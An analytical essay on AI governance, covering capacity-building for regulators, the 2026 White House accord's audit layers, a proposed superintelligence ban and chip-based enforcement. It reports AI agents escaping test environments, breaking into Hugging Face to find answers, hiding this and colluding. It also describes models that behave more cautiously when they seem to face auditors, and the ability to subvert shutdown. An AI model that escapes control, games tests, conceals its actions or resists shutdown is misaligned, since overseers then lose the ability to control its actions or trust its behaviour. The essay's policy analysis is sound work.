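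The last assumption matters most, because a government that could assemble a good regulator in six months would have little reason to start before a danger was clear. Britain's experience suggests that building one takes a few years even when ministers are keen. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and reports that the institute is becoming a model for other countries.

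The United States set up a similar centre in the same year but gave it much less money. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, the government had more than a year of warning before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Even so, after the release the White House hastily created a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

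### The case against the alternatives

Libertarians such as Adam Thierer would leave AI mostly to existing law and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the pollution of fuels that cheap reactors could have replaced. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They argue that people who would leave AI alone usually assume, often without saying so, that it will never become that powerful. If it does, governments will intervene anyway, and unprepared ones will probably do it badly.

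The precautionary principle, the main argument for strict early limits, has very different versions. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, people should not go ahead with a risky activity until they fully understand its possible harm, a condition that is never met. The 1992 Rio Declaration is milder. Under its rule, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective precautions. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website that considers the principle's use for AI, quotes this rule.

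Winter and Bullock reject the strict version of the precautionary principle because it would prohibit every revolutionary technology, since all of them have risks. They object less to the EU's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of failing to. It is harder for them to answer the argument that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian countries would continue the research if democracies stopped.

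They don't think anyone can yet calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This record is weak evidence about the risk of human extinction, because it can't include a case where humans went extinct.

A third approach, anticipatory governance, is to predict a technology's harms and regulate before they appear. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at this, and cite the American home-taping law of 1992. They admit that their own plan also relies on predictions, but much less specific ones: transformative AI may come, and it will probably have military uses. A government that hires computer scientists loses less from a wrong forecast than one that has passed a detailed statute about robots.

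### Staff, information and legal powers

Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important part of their plan. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that enough people are available in an emergency. They suggest better pay, faster recruitment and a "reserve corps" of people from industry the government could call in. In the June interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit is small, which suggests that the risk is real.

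Winter and Bullock want companies to publish some information and give the rest to the government in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners help examine the information, but it can also expose trade secrets or help an attacker. State laws such as SB 53 deal mostly with publication. For confidential reports, they want something like a rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department their safety test results and security measures every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

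Employees should also be protected when they warn a federal agency about a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a model like Claude Mythos to the public without warning, despite the damage this might have caused. American railway workers already have such protection when they report safety hazards.

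The proposal would have agencies, rather than legislatures, define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to lower the threshold.

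Winter and Bullock also advise Congress not to override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them. In 2025 a larger bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so any gap the ban created could have lasted. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a later House proposal that is closer to their advice, because it would pair a temporary override with federal provisions on frontier models.

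The proposal deliberately leaves out wider emergency powers. Its proponents think the US Department of War appeared to abuse such powers by using measures meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic, an American company, for its position in a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

### Waiting, preparing or regulating now

The best choice depends on when transformative AI arrives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a competent regulator takes five years to build. If transformative AI arrives within those five years and the government has done nothing, the harm is $100 billion. A half-built regulator prevents $40 billion of this harm and costs $1 billion. Rules written today prevent $80 billion but cost the economy $20 billion because some of them are wrong. If transformative AI arrives later, the example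 assumes that a government that waited still has time to prepare, which favors waiting.

| Total cost, in billions of dollars | AI arrives within five years | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 61 | 1 |
| Regulate now | 40 | 20 |

If *p* is the chance that AI arrives within five years, the average cost in billions of dollars is 100*p* for waiting, 1 + 60*p* for preparing and 20 + 20*p* for regulating now. Waiting is cheapest when *p* is below 2.5%, preparing between 2.5% and 47.5%, and regulating now above 47.5%. If waiting cost even $2 billion when AI took more than five years to arrive, preparing would be cheaper than waiting at every probability.

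Preparation becomes less attractive the longer it takes, because AI is more likely to arrive before the preparation is finished. The next table uses the same costs and assumes a 10% chance each year that AI arrives.

| Years needed to build the regulator | Chance that AI arrives first | Average cost of preparing | Average cost of regulating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | $17 billion | $25 billion |
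| 5 | 41% | $26 billion | $28 billion |
| 7 | 52% | $32 billion | $30 billion |
| 10 | 65% | $40 billion | $33 billion |

Regulating now becomes better than waiting once the regulator takes a little over six years to build. Slow hiring therefore strengthens the case for earlier rules, so a government that wants to avoid premature rules has to recruit quickly.

The results also depend on how good today's rules would be. If they prevented only $30 billion of harm, because legislators aimed them at the wrong technology, they would never be better than preparation. If they prevented $80 billion but cost the economy only $5 billion, they would be better whenever *p* was above 10%. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that regulation is often this cheap or even helps innovation, because clear rules reduce companies' uncertainty. For example, environmental standards led to carmakers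 such as Tesla and BYD. Both companies also had generous government support, so they are weak evidence for what rules achieve alone.

An average may be the wrong test when one outcome is so much worse than the other. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak proposes giving extra weight to worse outcomes while still giving some weight to better ones. This often leads to the same policies as the precautionary principle, but it also includes the downsides of precautions. One way to apply this weighting is to square the chance of the better outcome. A 20% chance of early arrival then counts as 36% (1 − 0.8²), and regulating now becomes the best choice when the actual chance of early arrival is above about 28%, instead of 47.5%.

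### Does a 5% chance justify almost any spending?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hardly worry about the cost of preparing. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its money, a 5% chance of some positive effect on "the most important invention in human history" would justify the cost a thousand times over.

A measure with a 0.005% chance of success breaks even only if success is worth 20,000 times its cost. IFP estimates that the US testing centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, so at those odds success would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion to justify a year's budget. This is conceivable if the centre helps to prevent a catastrophe, but "some positive impact" could be far smaller. The claim is easier to defend for a measure with a 5% chance of success, which breaks even if success is worth twenty times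 its cost.

The claim also leaves out the chance that new powers do harm. Suppose a $1 billion measure has a 5% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, for an average net gain of $4 billion. A 4% chance that officials use it to cause $100 billion of damage would cancel that gain. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures elsewhere in the essay, and they are right that a government could do little harm by becoming good at safety tests. Their claim is much less convincing for broad legal authority, where even a small chance of abuse may outweigh the benefit.

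Governments also can't buy unlimited expertise. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, the centre's $10 million from Congress would employ about 28 people, with nothing left for other costs. Bullock (2026), in an article restating the proposal, reports that Meta has offered leading AI researchers pay packages worth at least a billion dollars. If several governments and companies compete for the same few experts, much of any extra spending will raise salaries without adding expertise.

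Political attention is limited too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law, which supports Winter and Bullock's view that their proposals are politically realistic. But the bill authorised only $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

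A government can also weaken a regulator much faster than it can build one. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause publishing its model reviews. Two former officials said that by November the White House wanted the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress the staff's findings, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre more money.

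Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, but the same oversight allows politicians to silence a regulator whose findings are inconvenient. A government that wants the option to regulate later has to protect the agency's independence and publications as well as its budget.

### Precautions that pay for themselves

In *Beneficial Precaution*, Rubin (2020) looks for measures that would be worth having even if the danger never came. He starts from the problem that some specialists predict the Singularity is imminent, others call it science fiction, and policymakers can't judge who is right. Climate specialists disagreed similarly for about three decades. Governments could have spent that time building public transport, renewable energy and intelligent buildings, which would have been useful whether or not the planet was warming.

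Rubin mainly fears that the Singularity would leave much of the workforce unemployable and make inequality so extreme that democracy collapses. He therefore recommends retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts, and changing education to prepare people for leisure as well as work.

If such a programme costs $1 billion and brings $2 billion of benefits even without transformative AI, it is better than waiting, however likely or unlikely transformative AI is. People who disagree completely about the Singularity could therefore still support it. Most of Winter and Bullock's measures lack this advantage, since the two accept that their policies would be largely redundant if AI stopped improving. Better protection against the theft of trade secrets is one exception.

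But Rubin's measures would do little about the dangers that worry Winter and Bullock. Money for the arts won't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, and retraining people for service jobs helps less if machines can take those jobs too. His approach is a good way to choose the first measures, but some precautions are justified only by the possibility that the danger is real.

### What later AI systems could do

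In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also describe a more optimistic argument for putting off most preparation, though they reject much of it. The argument is that if a superintelligence has aims that conflict with ours, it will take over and our other plans won't matter, and if it has the aims we want, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. On this view, we should work only on giving it the right aims.

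MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand now will make little difference. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they would not postpone work on problems that arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that everyone else was relying on to restore the balance of power.

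Other problems arise later, but the best opportunities to deal with them come early. Governments may make major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. Since the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years, norms set now may still apply when AI makes it profitable to exploit the Solar System. Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much. Politicians and company heads usually serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably be the ones who decide how to use it.

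Like Bostrom and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse want rivals to agree on sharing the benefits before anyone knows who will win. They suggest the United States and China could also promise to respect each other's sovereignty. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting all of it. A leader who cares only about total dominance would refuse the bargain even now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

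This limits what a government can achieve by building capacity. A well-staffed agency can write a better testing rule in 2030 than legislators could today, but it can't recover an agreement that the parties would have accepted only while nobody knew who would win. Governments would need to negotiate such agreements while they were still building their regulators.

### Powers that nobody uses

People who want immediate binding limits object that a government may build this capacity and never use it. Bullock accepts that for them his proposal "does not go far enough", but he thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. He and Winter mention rules that would take effect only after a specified event, but they don't say what the event would be. Bullock also concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

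If officials in the illustration have only an even chance of using their powers in time, the half-built regulator prevents $20 billion of harm on average instead of $40 billion. Regulating now then becomes the best choice when the chance of early arrival is above about 32%.

Supporters of stronger rules also reject the fear that a country that regulates will fall behind a rival. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules to gain a lead will soon lose it. But if capabilities spread this quickly, one country's limits won't contain them for long. Effective limits would probably require an international agreement, and governments need skilled staff to negotiate one and check that others comply. People who want limits now therefore have good reason to support most of Winter and Bullock's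 hiring plans, while asking for a firm commitment to act.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making such a commitment by choosing a clear "trigger point" in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that if each advance looks modest, people will never agree that something serious has begun. But outsiders would struggle to measure how much of the researchers' work AI was doing, and setting any trigger requires some of the prediction that Winter and Bullock distrust. This trigger could also come too late, since a model might help someone make a biological weapon long before it had automated half of AI research.

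Legislators could limit the harm from a wrong guess by using the trigger to force a decision rather than impose a particular rule. For example, they could name several events in advance, require the regulator to recommend a response within sixty days of any of them, and commit themselves to a public vote. A false alarm would waste some weeks of work, and politicians who chose to do nothing would have to say so. Without an agreed trigger, companies can heavily influence the timing. In June 2026, Amodei, whose own company the new rules would cover, announced that the time for disclosure alone had passed.

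## The White House accord and the proposed superintelligence ban

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several leading companies broke out of their test environments, and some got into other organisations' computers. President Trump responded in September by signing an accord with six companies that leaves them to police themselves. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded by announcing a bill that would ban superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for violators.

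### What the six companies signed

Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Despite its name, the accord is about frontier models in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not listed, although both made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

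The companies agreed to set up four layers of control and audit. The original text had no dates, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
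| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure someone fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If a model under test reaches the Internet and starts attacking another company, the controls should detect and stop it. The internal team should find out why the model got so far, the outside auditor should test whether the fix works, and the directors should hear about all of it from people who don't report to the engineers responsible.

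No law requires the companies to follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

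The task force has put some pressure on the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force told them in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The December dates also make the promises easier to check, since anyone can see that a company without an auditor on 1 January is late. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. They must also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against.

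### Who may audit, and against what standard

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit a frontier model, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring software is switched on, while another might stage a hundred escape attempts and find that the software misses twenty. An auditor might also assess controls that it had helped to design.

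Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Patrick Sullivan, who makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), works for another audit firm, A-LIGN. Strict rules about who may audit would probably bring business to established firms like theirs and keep out cheaper rivals. According to the summary of Sullivan's article, a credible audit market protects careful auditors from "being undercut" as well as protecting the public.

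Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedies they propose, such as accreditation, but the gap is real. Human Resources Director, a trade publication that doesn't sell audits, also notes in *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) that the pact names no auditors. Twelve days before the accord, Krywko had reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

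The people Krywko interviewed disagreed about how to write one. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the internal risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about thirty AI companies, agreed that auditors need access to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he feared that auditors who had a desk at the company and went to Friday drinks would befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

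A standard would also have to deal with models that recognise their auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field didn't really know how to solve this. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but AI auditors have no equally reliable record of how a model behaves when it doesn't detect an audit.

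The government could settle some of these matters quickly by requiring auditors to disclose what they were paid, what they examined and what the company asked them to leave out. Specifying a test that a model can't recognise as a test would take longer, because nobody has one.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The Biden White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and their record gives some idea of what to expect from the accord. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangers, protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*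 (2023).

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. For example, the promise to protect weights became three questions, about cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

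The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. They did much worse on promises that brought them less publicity. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if only five companies scored anything and none earned more than two of the three points.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing information with the government. The average score of 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images is too high, because half the companies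 made no such models and most of those got the points automatically.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company might protect its weights well but say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. High scores are also hard to interpret, since a company may have been doing the same things before it made the promises. Many of the promises were vague too. Two of the researchers first scored all 480 combinations of company and question separately and agreed on 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses. The whole group then discussed the disagreements and settled each score.

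The average of 53% is probably too pessimistic a guide to the accord, because five of its six signatories were also in the study and averaged about 71%. The sixth, xAI, made no commitments in 2023. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and allow the public to verify them. The accord does better than the earlier commitments on the first two, because it sets deadlines and is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. But the auditors report to a committee of directors, and none of the four layers is a report to the public. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but may never learn what the auditor found.

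The 2023 commitments also show how long a temporary arrangement can last. The companies promised to keep them until regulations took over, and more than three years later Congress still hasn't passed any. The accord refers to future laws but sets no date for them.

### What the superintelligence ban would forbid

When Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, they referred to that summer's attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

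The bill would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, this includes any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

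All advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies would face forced dissolution, known as the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

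At present, companies can keep building more capable models while officials look for staff. The bill's pause would make them wait, so the companies with the most money and influence would want Congress to fund a good regulator. People who oppose AI altogether would have the opposite incentive, since they could prolong the pause by obstructing the agency. The pause could be long even if everyone wanted it to end, because Britain took a few years to build a smaller institute with ministers' enthusiastic support.

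### Would the ban catch today's models?

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, because a system would only have to "match" human performance over a "broad range" of tasks, rather than far exceed the best humans. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Current models already equal or beat most people at programming, mathematics, translation and many professional exams, so a prosecutor could argue that several products now on sale are illegal.

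The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, meaning abilities that may lead to superintelligence or make an AI hard to control. Common Dreams reports that the prohibited abilities include subverting shutdown commands. This concern is sensible, but an AI can have that ability without any tendency to use it. An agent that can edit files on its own computer, for example, may well be able to delete the program meant to turn it off. A ban on the ability could therefore cover ordinary programming tools. Banning the behaviour instead would depend on tests that models may recognise as tests.

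The magazine Reason raised a similar objection in November, in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Judging by the summary's wording, the criticism is largely right. The plan to remove dangerous capabilities under official supervision suggests that Sanders and Casar would rather repair many existing systems than destroy them. But people who risk twenty years in prison need to know in advance whether their product is legal, and they can't rely on an agency that doesn't yet exist to be reasonable.

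Congress could fix much of this by raising the standard to performance well above that of human experts in nearly every field. But nobody could confirm that a system had reached this level until somebody had built it. A ban meant to prevent such a system has to apply at an earlier stage, and the earlier it applies, the more harmless systems it will cover. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. This would be a more precise target, although AI companies already use their models for so much of their research that legislators would have to decide how much of this use to allow.

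### Miotti's case for prohibition now

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for prohibiting superintelligent AI six days before Trump and the companies signed the accord. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can't respond.

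Waiting to impose strict rules until the danger is clearer works only if a warning comes in time and governments act on it. A warning came in 2026, when more than a thousand agents cooperated to attack another company, and the federal government responded mainly with a voluntary accord. A legislature that didn't impose binding limits after that attack may not do so after the next incident either, especially if people get used to such incidents.

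A ban also keeps more options open, because Congress can repeal it, but nobody may be able to regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped. The ban would still give up a lot if the danger turned out to be small, and it might achieve little if another country went ahead. Miotti's argument is stronger against waiting than for any particular bill, since a hasty, poorly defined ban could fail in court or lose public support before the danger arrived.

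### Enforcing a halt through chips and data centres

A national ban would not stop development elsewhere, so Sanders and Casar would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. Any such agreement would need something that inspectors can find and count. They can't see an algorithm, but they can find the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model and the buildings that house them, which use enormous amounts of electricity. One of the main conditions for enforcement is a physical ingredient that governments can withhold, and AI chips meet that condition.

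Barnett's *The Closing Window* outlines an agreement of this kind, with a limit on training, monitored data centres and controls on new chips. A detailed draft agreement, published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. The prohibition would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for the riskiest models and a hundredth of California's, so it would halt frontier development rather than regulate it. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored data centre.

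If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a machine at the 16-chip limit would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. A university laboratory could keep such a machine without inspectors, because it couldn't train a prohibited model in any reasonable time.

Governments would begin by counting chips as they leave the factory. This is feasible because the few plants that make advanced chips rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, for the most difficult step. Owners would then declare where their existing chips are and move the larger groups to approved sites. Inspectors could visit those sites, and governments could look for undeclared ones using satellite images, electricity use and ordinary intelligence work. A country that found evidence of cheating could demand an inspection and, if the inspection was refused, stop supplying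 chips.

Checking what a declared data centre is doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. If a halt let people keep using existing models, inspectors would need to distinguish training from use without learning commercial or military secrets. Closing the data centres would be simpler to verify, but it would take away services that more than a billion people use.

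The limits would also need regular revision, because better training methods would undermine them as they do the EU's threshold. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 within fourteen months, and developers could then reach it without entering the monitored range. This is why such agreements usually also restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would be far harder to enforce, because researchers can work on algorithms with little equipment.

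Supporters of an international halt accept that it would have serious disadvantages. Everyone would lose the benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Authoritarian governments might gain in some circumstances. Supporters still think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

Sanders had already tried a more direct approach in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Officials could enforce it easily because a building site is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence. But existing data centres would keep running, and better algorithms and newer chips could make them more productive. The bill would also delay projects that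 have nothing to do with frontier models.

### What chip smuggling implies

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but has found the chips difficult to track. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

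Even the lowest figure, 10,000 chips, would be enough to complete a training run prohibited by the draft agreement in about three days, if the chips were all H100s working together. With 140,000, it would take about five hours. The smuggled chips almost certainly aren't all in one place, so no single developer could use them this way. Still, an agreement that was evaded as widely as the export controls would not reliably prevent anyone from training a frontier model.

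Chip smuggling might be less of a problem under an international agreement. At present, the United States is trying to keep chips out of China, whose government wants its companies to have them. If China joined, it would have to let others inspect its data centres, and it and the United States would be equally keen to catch each other cheating. A group of 140,000 chips would also use roughly 200 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide from a government that is looking for it. The smuggling figures are therefore a better guide to what one country can enforce alone than to what several could enforce together. They are a bad sign for any plan China doesn't join, particularly since China also makes its own AI chips.

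The wide range of the estimate may be the bigger problem. The highest figure is tens of times the lowest because nobody has a reliable record of where the chips went. Inspectors can't verify that a country has declared all its chips unless they know roughly how many it has, and factories add to the uncounted stock every month. A government that opposes a ban today could still start a register of new chips, at modest cost, to keep the option of joining an enforceable agreement later.
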